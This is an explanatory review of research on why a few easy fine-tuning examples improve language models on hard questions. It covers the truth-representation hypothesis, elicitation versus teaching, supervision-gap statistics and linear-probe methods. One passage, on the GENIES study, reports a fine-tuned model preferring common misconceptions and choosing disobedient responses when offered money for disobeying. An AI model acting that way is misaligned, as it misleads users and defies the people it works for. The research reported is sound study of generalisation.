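# Why fine-tuning on a few examples may draw out existing knowledge rather than teach new skills: the role of truth representations

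## The hypothesis and what it claims

Language models given a few easy questions with answers often answer hard questions nearly as well as models given hard examples. One proposed explanation is that the easy examples teach the model very little and instead lead it to answer from an internal representation of whether a text is true. The model would already have this representation before it was given the examples, and the representation should work the same way for any topic at any level of difficulty.

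Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) proposed this explanation in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, after a series of question-answering experiments. They were studying how to train a model on problems that people struggle to label. On sufficiently specialised physics problems, for example, even people with doctorates can be wrong as much as 40 per cent of the time. Their results suggested that hard labels might often be unnecessary. Ten worked examples at about third-grade level improved Mixtral-8x7B's performance on college problems almost as much as ten college examples did. After seeing a few high-school computer science questions, Llama-2-70b correctly answered a college question about how quickly an unlimited number of processors could execute a short program. Overall, easy examples usually gave 70 to 100 per cent of the improvement that hard ones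 gave. Later, however, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked questions by how thousands of models had performed on them and found that neither easy nor hard training data helped consistently across the whole range of difficulty.

Hase and colleagues gave this explanation in one sentence of their discussion section. They suggested that the result "could be because" this kind of training encourages models to answer from "truthfulness" representations, which "should be invariant across domain and data hardness". None of their experiments looked for such a representation or checked whether the answers depended on one. As evidence that such representations exist, they cited Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found in *The Geometry of Truth* that true and false statements separate cleanly in the internal states of the larger Llama-2 models.

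The two papers are less closely connected than the citation suggests. Marks and Tegmark used simple declarative sentences, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and limited their main datasets to ones their models were very likely to understand. They explicitly excluded correct question answering from their definition of truth, so "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value under it. Hase and colleagues tested only question answering, and varied its difficulty. The papers presumably connect because a question joined to a candidate answer can be treated as a statement, but the step from simple sentences to college exam questions was a conjecture in 2024.

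### How a model learns and answers

A language model starts as a neural network with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, developers adjust those weights over an enormous body of text so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting base model holds a great deal of information about the world in its weights, but pretraining does not reward correct answers as such. The text includes jokes, common errors and exam papers with no answer key, and the model learns to continue all of them. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards, for instance to turn the base model into an assistant.

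Fine-tuning fits a pretrained model to a task using examples. It can change every weight, but this is often unnecessary. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the network's weight matrices. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter expresses the change to it as the product of two thin matrices with about 262,000 numbers in total, 0.4 per cent as many as the full matrix. Hase and colleagues used QLoRA, a memory-saving variant of LoRA, with rank-16 adapters and 160 training examples.

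In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights. The worked examples go into the prompt before the new question, and the model continues the pattern. Hase and colleagues count this as fine-tuning too, and they gave the model the ten easy examples this way. Whatever the model used to answer the college questions was therefore either already in its weights or in those ten examples.

A model processes a prompt through several dozen layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each vector can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. In Llama-2-70b, a vector has 8,192 entries. The model produces its answer from the final layer's vector at the last token, so information about a question can affect the answer only if it reaches that position.

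A linear probe is a simple instrument for finding out what activations contain. It assigns a weight to each entry of the activation vector $z$ and adds up the results:

$$f(z; w) = w^T z$$

Training the probe means finding weights $w$ that give, for example, high scores to true statements and low scores to false ones. If the probe then sorts statements that were not in its training data, the information is present in the activations in an easily readable form, but this does not show that the model uses it. Hase and colleagues also used linear probes, as another way to get answers from a frozen model. They computed one vector for each answer option and picked the option with the highest score. Probes trained on easy questions could also pick out answers to hard ones. This comes close to the hypothesis but does not confirm it, because the probes may detect truth or whatever else distinguishes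 the right option in an exam.

### Four claims in one

The hypothesis bundles together four claims, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

The first claim is that the knowledge needed to answer a hard question is already in the pretrained weights. If so, the same ten examples should do little for a model that lacks the knowledge, and the gains should fall mainly on questions whose answers one could have extracted from the model in some other way. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found this pattern for rote facts. The study fine-tuned a model to match terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, with their identifiers, then tested it on 378 terms left out of training. For 40 of these, the model had produced the right identifier at least once under random sampling before fine-tuning. Those 40 were substantially more likely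 to be answered correctly afterwards, while success on the other 338 was negligible.

The hypothesis requires the model to have the relevant knowledge and to mark statements as true or false in a common internal way. A probe fitted to statements about the locations of cities should then also sort true from false statements about Spanish vocabulary, because true and false statements separate along the same line in both topics, which researchers call a truth direction. This prediction could fail even if the model represented both kinds of fact. The two could share no signal, and a separate probe for each would still score perfectly.

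A base model could carry such a mark and still answer with whatever text seems most likely. The hypothesis therefore also claims that *a few examples make the model's answers depend on the mark*. Before the examples, a probe of the activations should distinguish true from false statements better than the model's answers do. Afterwards, this gap should shrink while the probe's accuracy stays about the same, and altering the mark should change the answers more than it did before. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports such a gap for negated statements about geography. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe separated true statements from false ones without error, but OLMo 2's answers favoured the true statements only weakly, and Apertus's favoured the false ones. Fine-tuning corrected both models' answers, and the probes remained perfectly accurate. However, two other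 base models had no such gap, and OLMo 2's fine-tuning used about 940,000 conversations, including thousands of requests to judge whether something was true. Post-training can therefore connect answers to information the model already had, but these results do not show whether ten examples are enough.

If all of this holds, it is enough to explain the success on hard questions. The examples settle which signal the answers follow, and the gain carries over because the signal is the same across topics and levels of difficulty. Ten easy biology questions should therefore improve answers to hard physics questions about as much as ten hard physics questions would. The gain should also fail wherever the signal does not carry over, and some such cases are known. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted to plain factual statements in some early layers classified negated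 statements almost exactly backwards, true as false and false as true. This error disappeared only in the middle layers. The hypothesis therefore requires the signal to be the same at the depth in the network from which the answer draws.

### Elicitation, teaching and format learning

Elicitation is a gain in performance from making a model use knowledge or skill it already had. For example, a colleague who grew up speaking Portuguese but has only spoken English at the office may switch languages after a single "bom dia". Teaching is a gain from knowledge or skill the model lacked before, as when another colleague takes two years of evening classes in Portuguese. Format learning is learning only what an answer should look like. An exam candidate who finds out that the grading machine reads pencilled-in boxes, not written sentences, will score better without knowing more about the subject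 or thinking harder.

Test scores are a poor way to tell whether fine-tuning drew out an existing ability or taught a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can score the same before training, and that accuracy can rise with more data in either case. They treat format learning as a further effect, which appears early in training and could be mistaken for a new ability.

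Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to draw the boundary through behaviour. What counts for them is whether the base model could practically have produced the answer, given a finite budget of attempts. Training that stays close to the base model acts as a reweighting:

$$q(y|x) \propto p_0(y|x)\,\exp\left[-\frac{E(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

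Here $p_0$ is the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $q$ is the probability after training, and $E$ is low for answers that the training favours. The constant $\beta$ sets how close the trained model stays to the base model. Suppose the base model gives the right answer one time in a hundred and a particular wrong answer half the time. For the right answer to become more likely than the wrong one, its $E$ must be lower by more than $\beta \ln 50$, or about $3.9\beta$. Such a shift can look like a new ability on a benchmark, but Li and Liu would still call it elicitation.

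This criterion has a drawback for the truth hypothesis. Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where any model that picks among four letters will sometimes be right by luck. Being able to produce the right answer therefore doesn't show whether the model had the knowledge. To find out, researchers have to look at the model's activations or control what it knew beforehand.

A model can generalise even when fine-tuning only elicits an ability it already has. Hase and colleagues describe their result as true generalisation, and in the same paragraph they write that "we do not conclude that we are teaching LMs entirely new skills". Generalisation concerns how far the test questions are from the training questions, while elicitation concerns where the ability came from. The colleague who hears "bom dia" and goes on to discuss tax law in fluent Portuguese has generalised far beyond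 the example, using Portuguese they already knew.

### Rival explanations

Several other accounts would also predict good answers to hard questions after a few easy examples.

- Format learning: the examples may only show the model what kind of reply to give, although Hase and colleagues argue against this on the ground that scores varied with the difficulty of the examples even when the format stayed the same.
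- Memorised test answers: the hard questions may have appeared in the pretraining text together with their answers, which Hase and colleagues could not rule out for any of their four datasets.
- A signal of what people would say: the internal mark may track what is commonly believed, which Marks and Tegmark could not separate from truth because they used uncontroversial statements.
- Separate correctness signals for each task: a general truth direction may exist and do no work, as the experiments in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggest, where pushing activations along directions specific to one domain raised confidence in correct answers and pushing them along the general direction made performance slightly worse.
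- Real learning: the examples may convey something new that easy and hard questions have in common, such as a way of working through the options.

Some of these rival explanations partly overlap with the hypothesis. Reciting a memorised answer after ten examples would still be elicitation, because the model already had that knowledge, but it would require no representation of truth. Separate correctness signals would also be consistent with the first of the four claims, but there would be no common mark.

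*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) offers a still closer account. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writer, and a model might learn to represent a truthful kind whose traits recur across subjects. The researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers in some categories of question, and its truthfulness improved in held-out categories. Training on a fifth of the data worked as well as training on four fifths. On this account, the examples select a type of author, whereas in the hypothesis of Hase and colleagues they select a property of the statement. Either could produce the same transfer from easy questions to hard ones.

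### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the wider idea behind this, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA*. They hold that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, by which they mean post-training, teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, and human judges rated its replies as equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43 per cent of comparisons. The truth hypothesis keeps the claim about pretraining but drops the claim about formats, since the ten examples are supposed to supply more than a format.

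By 2026 the idea had both defenders and serious critics, who disagreed partly over what "superficial" means. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on 1,000 reasoning examples only formats an ability that pretraining supplied, and that no amount of post-training can go beyond it. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replaced the vague wording with a measure, the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task. They found that a few kilobytes are often enough for strong performance, though getting the best performance a base model is capable of may take megabytes or gigabytes. By contrast, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, found that shallow changes captured safety behaviour well but left a clear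 gap in mathematics and truthfulness. Raghavendra and colleagues had reported in 2024, according to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), that style stops improving after about 100 examples while reasoning keeps getting better. Laubrock found partial support for the idea. From the middle layers on, swapping the representation of the text between base and post-trained models had little effect on most judgements, but earlier layers had changed in several cases.

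Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) go furthest against the idea in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*. They argue that current post-training mainly fits models to the behaviours and benchmarks that developers evaluate them on, and they show that models post-trained from scratch reach scores that are far from trivial. This is a good reason to doubt that post-training at today's scale is superficial, but a much weaker reason to doubt Hase and colleagues' explanation, because ten third-grade questions in a prompt contain very little that a model could be fitted to.

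## Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Hase and colleagues used four collections of questions that include some record of each question's difficulty. They gave a model either easy or hard examples from a collection, then tested it only on the hard questions. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions from American schools, covering third to eighth grade. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and they used five of its science and mathematics subjects, with 1,143 high-school questions and 603 college questions. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts. GSM8k contains school arithmetic problems with no answer options.

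The team measured the difficulty of a question in seven ways. Six were the school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking involved (from remembering a fact to evaluating a claim), the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how poorly a group of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters predicted the answer. Each dataset had only some of these measures. In ARC, for example, questions for grades 3 to 5 counted as easy and questions for grade 8 as hard. In GSM8k, problems with two or three steps were easy and problems with six to eleven were hard. Different questions often counted as hard under different measures, but Llama-2-70b scored lower on the harder questions under nearly every measure.

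Most results come from the base version of Llama-2-70b. Its prompts included ten examples for ARC and MMLU, and eight for StrategyQA and GSM8k, where the examples also showed the reasoning. In other runs, the team trained a linear probe or a QLoRA adapter on 160 examples. They repeated each experiment with five random selections of examples.

### The supervision gap recovered

To compare easy and hard examples, Hase and colleagues defined the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

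$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. "Unsupervised" is the model's score with no examples (zero-shot), and the other two are its scores after easy and after hard examples. Suppose a model gets 50 per cent of the hard questions right with no examples, 58 per cent after hard examples and 57 per cent after easy ones. The gain from easy examples is 7 points and the gain from hard ones is 8, so the SGR is 7/8, or about 88 per cent.

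The SGR is unstable when the hard examples barely raise the score. If they had raised it from 50 per cent to only 52, and the easy ones to 51.5, the SGR would be 75 per cent. A one-point change in the easy examples' score would move the SGR to 125 or 25 per cent. On a test of 603 questions, one point is about six questions, and the standard error of a score near 50 per cent is about two points. If the hard examples do not raise the score at all, the SGR is undefined.

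The gains from examples were mostly small. When Hase's team drew both examples and test questions from all levels of difficulty, ten examples raised Llama-2-70b's accuracy from 85.9 to 91.8 per cent on ARC and from 48.3 to 56.8 per cent on MMLU. Eight examples with reasoning raised it from 62.4 to 72.9 per cent on StrategyQA. The exception was GSM8k, where accuracy rose from 4.8 to 56.2 per cent.

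On hard questions alone, the estimates behind the range of 70 to 100 per cent differed greatly in certainty:

| Questions | Measure of difficulty | SGR (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 96 | 86 to 106 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 98 | 62 to 134 |
| ARC | Kind of thinking | 100 | 80 to 120 |
| MMLU | High school or college | 97 | 38 to 156 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 72 | −21 to 165 |
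| GSM8k | Reasoning steps | 79 | 19 to 139 |

Hase and colleagues call these results statistically significant, but the p-values they list for MMLU and StrategyQA are both 0.079, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence is stronger than those p-values suggest, because the estimates are more precise when the test includes questions of every difficulty, at 100 per cent (± 27) for MMLU and 87 per cent (± 32) for StrategyQA. On MMLU, the SGR was also near 100 per cent for Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. These results suggest that easy examples recover much of the gap, but on most of these tests the data are too imprecise to distinguish a recovery of 70 per cent from one of 100 per cent.

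The benefit was smaller when the difference in difficulty was larger. When the model was tested on college questions, eighth-grade ARC questions in the prompt recovered 74 per cent of the gap and third-grade ones recovered 57 per cent. The college results are uncertain enough that this 17-point drop would be weak evidence alone, but the team also saw some decline with their other training methods.

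Hase and colleagues cite contrary results from 2020, in which BERT, an older and much smaller language model, did worse on common-sense questions after fine-tuning on easy data than after fine-tuning on hard data. They think the results differ because Llama-2-70b learned far more in pretraining. We would expect this if fine-tuning elicits knowledge, since a model that knows more has more to draw out, but they did not run their own tests on BERT.

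Easy data also has a practical advantage, because people make fewer mistakes when they label it. On MMLU, a linear probe did better on the hard questions after training on easy data with 10 per cent of labels wrong than after training on hard data with 20 per cent wrong.

### The check for format learning

Format learning would also produce an SGR near 100 per cent, since easy examples show the form of an answer as well as hard ones do. The scoring method limits this problem for ARC and MMLU. The team took whichever answer option the model gave the highest probability, so the model could not lose marks for replying in the wrong form. But on GSM8k the model had to write out a solution and a final answer, and learning how to lay out a solution may account for a large part of the rise from 4.8 per cent.

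Hase and colleagues tested this explanation with prompts that supplied the format and almost nothing else. They had ChatGPT write trivial questions in the layout of MMLU and StrategyQA, such as what colour the sky is when it's sunny. If only format mattered, these should have worked as well as real exam questions, but they didn't. Accuracy on hard test questions varied with the difficulty of the examples, and in three of four comparisons the best set of examples beat the others by a statistically significant margin. On StrategyQA without written reasoning, hard examples did not improve Llama-2-70b's accuracy on hard questions.

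This is good evidence against format learning as the whole explanation, but it is also a problem for the truth hypothesis. "Blue" is a true answer to the question about the sky. If examples work by leading the model to answer from a signal that is the same at every level of difficulty, trivial questions should work as well as any others, and third-grade questions as well as eighth-grade ones. A possible explanation is that trivial questions fit too many signals. A model can get the sky question right by choosing the word that most often appears near "sky", so the example does little to make the model rely on truth instead. If so, the difficulty of the examples still matters, because it affects which signal the model picks up.

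Memorised test answers are harder to rule out, and Hase and colleagues recommend repeating the experiments with private questions or questions written after a model's training data ends. They note that Qwen-72b appears to have been trained on StrategyQA. Memorisation would raise the zero-shot score too, but only if the model gives memorised answers without being prompted by examples. If it needs examples first, memorisation would look the same as easy-to-hard generalisation.

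### When models' mistakes define difficulty

Kordi and colleagues based difficulty on how models had actually performed. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, had recorded the answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 models to each of six datasets. These included ARC, GSM8k and MMLU-Pro, a more demanding version of MMLU. The team analysed the records with item response theory, which test designers use to estimate the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students together. In the version they chose, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

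$$P(r_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ the question's difficulty. A model whose ability matches the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance. If its ability is one unit higher the chance is 73 per cent, and if one unit lower, 27 per cent.

They sorted each dataset by difficulty, divided it into ten equal bins, fine-tuned a model on one bin and tested it on the other nine. They did this with seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and measured how much each score differed from the model's zero-shot score.

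The gains were greatest in bins close to the training bin and shrank with distance, sometimes until the model did worse than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest bin helped Qwen2.5-14B with other easy bins, but its performance fell quickly in the harder half. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made it worse at easy ones. ARC scores hardly changed with the choice of training bin. On GSM8k, transfer was moderate in the Qwen models, and there was almost none in the Llama models.

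Kordi and colleagues say this directly challenges the claim that easy supervision is enough for hard tasks. But the two teams' experiments differ in at least four ways, each of which affects what the results imply about elicitation.

One difference between the two papers is how they define hard questions. The model-based ranking was only weakly related to school grade and most other human measures of difficulty. It put a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it forward in the hardest bin, and a college question about classifying an enzyme in the easiest. A college question that most models can answer is ideal for elicitation, because the models already have the knowledge. The hardest model-based bin consists of questions that thousands of models got wrong, and many of those models may not have known the answers. If fine-tuning elicits existing knowledge,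 it should transfer well to questions that are hard for people and poorly to questions that are hard for models, which is roughly what the two papers found.

That cannot be the full explanation, because training on hard bins often improved performance on other hard questions in a way that training on easy examples did not. Perhaps the hardest bins contain many questions whose most obvious answer is wrong, and training on them teaches a model to rely less on the obvious answer. Nobody has tested this, but if it's right, the model would be learning something new that easy examples cannot teach.

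The amount of training also differed. A prompt doesn't change the weights, and Hase's team generally made about 12 updates to a small adapter. Kordi and colleagues trained every parameter for five passes through the data, or roughly 750 updates for a bin of about 1,200 MMLU-Pro questions. Fitting a whole network to a narrow set of questions can damage its existing abilities. Such damage would explain scores below zero-shot much better than a missing truth signal would, because if training failed to pick up that signal, scores should stay at the zero-shot level.

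The third difference is that Kordi's team did not compare easy training with training on equally hard questions. They left out the diagonal of each results table, because testing a model on the bin it had trained on would mean reusing the same questions. Their results therefore show how much easy training improved on zero-shot, but they have no equivalent of the Hard term in the SGR. A one-point gain on the hardest bin would be an SGR of 10% if hard training gained ten points, but 100% if hard training also gained one. Training on the neighbouring bin is a partial substitute for hard training. It usually did better than training on distant bins, so gains do shrink with distance, but we can't express that decline as an SGR.

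### Models with no gap left to recover

The remaining difference is that Kordi and colleagues started with instruction-tuned models, while Hase's main results came from a base model. Instruction tuning already trains a model to answer questions. If that training draws out what the model knows, ten or even a thousand more examples may have nothing left to draw out.

Suppose a base model scores 48 per cent with no examples and 57 per cent after either easy or hard ones, so its SGR is 100 per cent. Now suppose that instruction tuning has already raised the zero-shot score to 57 per cent. Easy and hard examples then add nothing, and the SGR is zero divided by zero. The model's knowledge is unchanged, and it may still use the same internal signal, but an experiment that measures transfer by improvement will find none.

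This is an inference from the two designs, and neither team showed it. Two of Kordi's results fit it. On ARC, an old and fairly easy benchmark on which models can be expected to do well already, training on any bin produced almost no gain. On MATH, a set of competition problems, fine-tuning on the dataset's own answers or solutions lowered every model's score, so the team had to replace them with correct solutions that Qwen and Llama models had written. It seems that these models could already solve many of the problems and lost ability when they imitated another style of solution.

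This explanation does not account for MMLU-Pro, where fine-tuning did help in difficulty bins near the training bin. Hase and colleagues also tested the chat version of Llama-2-70b and describe their findings as robust across model families. A direct test would compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model on the same bins. If the explanation is right, the base model should improve across many bins after fine-tuning on easy examples, while the instruction-tuned version should improve little after fine-tuning on examples of any difficulty.

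### Results from 2026

Research in 2026 extended these experiments, mostly using far more than ten examples. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied both the amount and the difficulty of training data. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Math models on between 1,000 and 128,000 mathematics problems and measured difficulty by the length of the worked solution. For a fixed number of problems, the models performed best after training on problems of medium difficulty. As the number of problems grew, the best difficulty increased.

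Their explanation involves two sources of error. Leaving out constants and a small remainder, they bound the difference between a model's loss on test questions and its loss on training questions by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{train}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{pre}})}{n}} \;+\; \mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})$$

The KL term measures how far training moves the model from its pretrained state, and $n$ is the number of training examples. The TV term measures how much the test questions differ from the training questions. Hard examples probably require the model to change more, which is risky when there are few of them. Easy examples require less change but differ more from hard test questions. Liu and colleagues call this an interpretation, since the bound does not prove that harder data always moves a model further.

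The bound helps show how much the truth hypothesis would add. If ten examples only connect answers to an existing signal, fine-tuning barely has to change the model, so the first term can be small even though $n$ is tiny. The second term would still be large if the model trained on third-grade questions and was tested on college ones. But if the signal worked equally well at both levels, the model could do much better than the bound guarantees.

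In a controlled experiment with artificial arithmetic problems, however, Liu and colleagues found that training on easy problems did harm. They first trained a model on problems of two to eight operations, then fine-tuned it at a single level of difficulty and tested it on problems of up to twenty operations. Fine-tuning on relatively easy problems improved its results on easy tests but lowered them on harder ones. When there was too little data, fine-tuning on very hard problems lowered its results at every level of difficulty. This resembles the losses Kordi and colleagues reported. Dataset size alone can't reconcile Kordi's results with Hase's, though, because Kordi's bins were small too, from about 76 questions to 1,200.

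Results from reinforcement learning are more favourable to easy data. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) studies small models on MATH problems, which come in five difficulty levels.

The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces the better ones. After training on only the easier problems (levels 1 to 3), the model solved 29.0 per cent of level 4 problems, compared with 24.9 per cent after training on all five levels. It did even worse after training on a random selection of problems the same size as the easy set, so shorter training does not explain the advantage of the easy set. The result can be explained without truth representations, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every sampled answer to a hard problem is wrong.

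For some skills, training on hard examples works better. In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026), a translation system rendered 78.7 per cent of specialist terms correctly when its terminology training data contained no hard examples, and 89.9 per cent when the same amount of data contained only hard ones. Making a quarter of the examples hard gave 71 per cent of that improvement. Using the right term throughout a translation depends more on practice than on judging whether statements are true, so the truth hypothesis does not predict that easy examples would be enough. But the result shows that easy-to-hard transfer is not a general property of fine-tuning. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a student model learned from a teacher's feedback on the student's own attempts at mathematics problems, and training on only very easy or only very hard problems generally did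 worse than training on a varied mixture.

Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, changed the form of a problem while keeping its solution the same. The main task was to find the shortest time needed to finish a job, such as mowing a lawn, when some steps can happen at once. They wrote each problem in ordinary language, as a graph and as Python code. Training on easy problems could help with hard ones in the same form, but training on graphs or code did not reliably help with problems in ordinary language. After training on graphs, a small Qwen model given a problem in words added up the times of all the steps. Going from easy problems to hard ones may therefore be one of the easier kinds of generalization, and success at it is limited evidence that what the model uses is independent of the question's form.

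### Judging answers instead of producing them

If a model has a general sense of which answers are correct, it should be able to judge hard solutions even when it cannot write them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They treated MATH levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard, then used the easy levels to train generators, which write solutions, and reward models, which score them. Their labels were all reliable but covered only easy problems, whereas in weak-to-strong generalisation a weaker model supplies unreliable labels.

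The generators did fairly well. On a test with all five levels, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 32.2 per cent after training on easy solutions and 35.4 per cent after training on solutions of every level. With a second, lower-quality set of solutions, the scores were 24.8 and 25.6 per cent. Sun and colleagues suspect that the difference was smaller because a model learns only the format of the task from poor solutions, but also learns how to solve problems from good ones. If so, a small difference between the two kinds of training can mean that the model learned little from either.

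The reward models generalised better from easy problems to hard ones. The team sampled many solutions to each problem and chose the final answer by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. This beat a simple majority vote, and the advantage was larger on the hard problems even though the reward model was trained only on easy ones. In programming, choosing the best of 16 attempts with a reward model trained on introductory tasks raised a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate on interview-level tasks from 3.3 to 10.7 per cent. This kind of selection can only find a correct solution that the generator has already produced, so it is elicitation in Li and Liu's sense.

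Sun and colleagues then used the reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter generator by reinforcement learning. Its overall score rose from 28.8 to 34.0 per cent, above the 33.0 per cent of the best earlier model, which was trained on problems of all levels. Most of the improvement was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1 to 53.8 per cent. On hard problems it rose from 14.9 to 16.0 per cent. The researchers chose not to report SGR because models with only easy supervision sometimes beat models trained on all levels, which would put the ratio above 100 per cent.

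If the truth hypothesis is right, a reward model trained on easy problems should also work on hard ones. The success of these reward models is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it first appears, because they learned from large sets of labels, many of them for individual steps. They could have learned to recognise sound algebra, which looks much the same in easy and hard problems.

### When truth and plausibility come apart

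In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) looked at whether training a model on answers that people can easily check makes it favour honest answers elsewhere. They fine-tuned LLaMA-30B to pick the better of two responses to an instruction, then measured its accuracy on a different kind of instruction. They built 69 pairs of training and test data. Some pairs were designed only to be far apart, such as easy and hard problems, and others to reveal whether the model had learned the wrong thing.

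The model often did well when the training and test questions were merely far apart in topic or difficulty. After training on Python problems, it chose the better response to questions about American history 84 per cent of the time. After training on easy visual-pattern puzzles, it chose the better response to much harder ones 75 per cent of the time. Results like these would usually count as evidence that training had drawn out a general idea of what makes an answer good.

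The other pairs showed that this conclusion was wrong. After training on a mixture of general instructions and MMLU questions, the model preferred responses that repeated common misconceptions, and it preferred plainly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Clymer and colleagues concluded that it had learned to favour the kind of person who appears in internet text, which is close to the persona account of truthfulness. The training data had not distinguished such a person from a truthful one.

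The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a rule that needs no training, which is to choose whichever response the base model finds more likely. The fine-tuned model's choices matched the rule's on 70 per cent of test examples, but matched the correct answers on only 66 per cent. This does not mean that the model was measuring likelihood directly. If it were, its mistakes should have overlapped most with the rule's where likelihood had worked well on the training data, but this relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.2. The researchers suggest instead that fine-tuning favours features that are common in pretraining text, though they describe their evidence for this as weak.

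Clymer and colleagues define elicitation as the model's accuracy divided by the accuracy it reaches after training on the test task itself. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent with no training (its zero-shot score), 85 per cent after training on a different task and 95 per cent after training on the test task. Elicitation is 85/95, or 89 per cent, but the SGR would be only 33 per cent, because the training closed 5 of the 15 available points. A high elicitation figure can therefore reflect a good starting point, so they also report differential elicitation, which subtracts the zero-shot score from the numerator and is about 5 per cent in this example.

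Reading the answer from the model's activations helped somewhat. On the 15 most difficult pairs, a method based on the mean-difference direction reached a differential elicitation of 12 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for LoRA fine-tuning and a rough ceiling of 48 per cent, but it was close to chance or worse on 6 of the pairs. Methods aimed at truthfulness were competitive but did not do best. The models were choosing between responses, not writing them, and they are old and small by current standards. But larger LLaMA models did no better on average on the pairs designed to reveal mistakes, so greater size alone may not solve the problem.

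### From transfer to mechanism

When ten third-grade questions in a prompt raise a model's score on college physics, the model must already have the knowledge it uses. The same is true of ten college questions, because they do not contain the answers to hundreds of others. Both scores in the SGR therefore measure elicitation when the examples are in the prompt, and a ratio near 100 per cent means that easy and hard examples elicit knowledge about equally well.

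Improvement after training on easy examples does not show what the examples draw out. Three models could gain equally even if one answers from a single signal for truth, another has a separate signal for each subject, and the third gives the answer that a well-informed writer would probably give. On an ordinary exam, they will usually choose the same option, because the correct answer is true, fits its subject and is what a good student would write. Adding more questions of this kind will therefore not distinguish between the models.

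Questions about popular misconceptions can distinguish the first model from the third, because the true answer differs from the likely one. They are much less useful for identifying the second. A model with separate signals for biology, physics and history could answer every question correctly, just as a model with one signal for all three could. The difference would be visible only in their activations.

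## How a truth direction is found

Researchers look for a truth direction by giving a model true and false statements and comparing its activations on the two sets. Marks and Tegmark, whose results Hase and colleagues cited, did this with the Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Much of their work went into removing any other differences between the true and false statements.

### From statements to activations

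Marks and Tegmark generated their statements from templates, such as "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" and "x is larger than y", with numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Each city appeared in one true statement with its correct country and one false statement with a wrong country. They sampled the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that a probe couldn't score well just by learning that statements ending in "China" tend to be true. They also negated the city and Spanish statements with "not", and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". For harder tests, they used three less tidy collections from earlier work, the largest with almost 32,000 statements.

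The model then reads one statement at a time, with no instructions or examples, and the researchers record its activations at the final full stop. This is the first position where the model has processed the whole statement, and the full stop is the same in every statement. When Marks and Tegmark recorded activations at the last word instead, the activations sometimes clustered by word, with all statements ending in "China" grouped together, for example. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found that without the full stop, true and false statements became slightly distinguishable in the model's input, before any layer had processed it, because the measurement was picking up the answer word itself.

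Researchers then plot the activations. Each activation has thousands of entries, so they use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most. This method doesn't use the truth labels, so if true and false statements form separate groups on the plot, truth must be among the largest differences between the activations.

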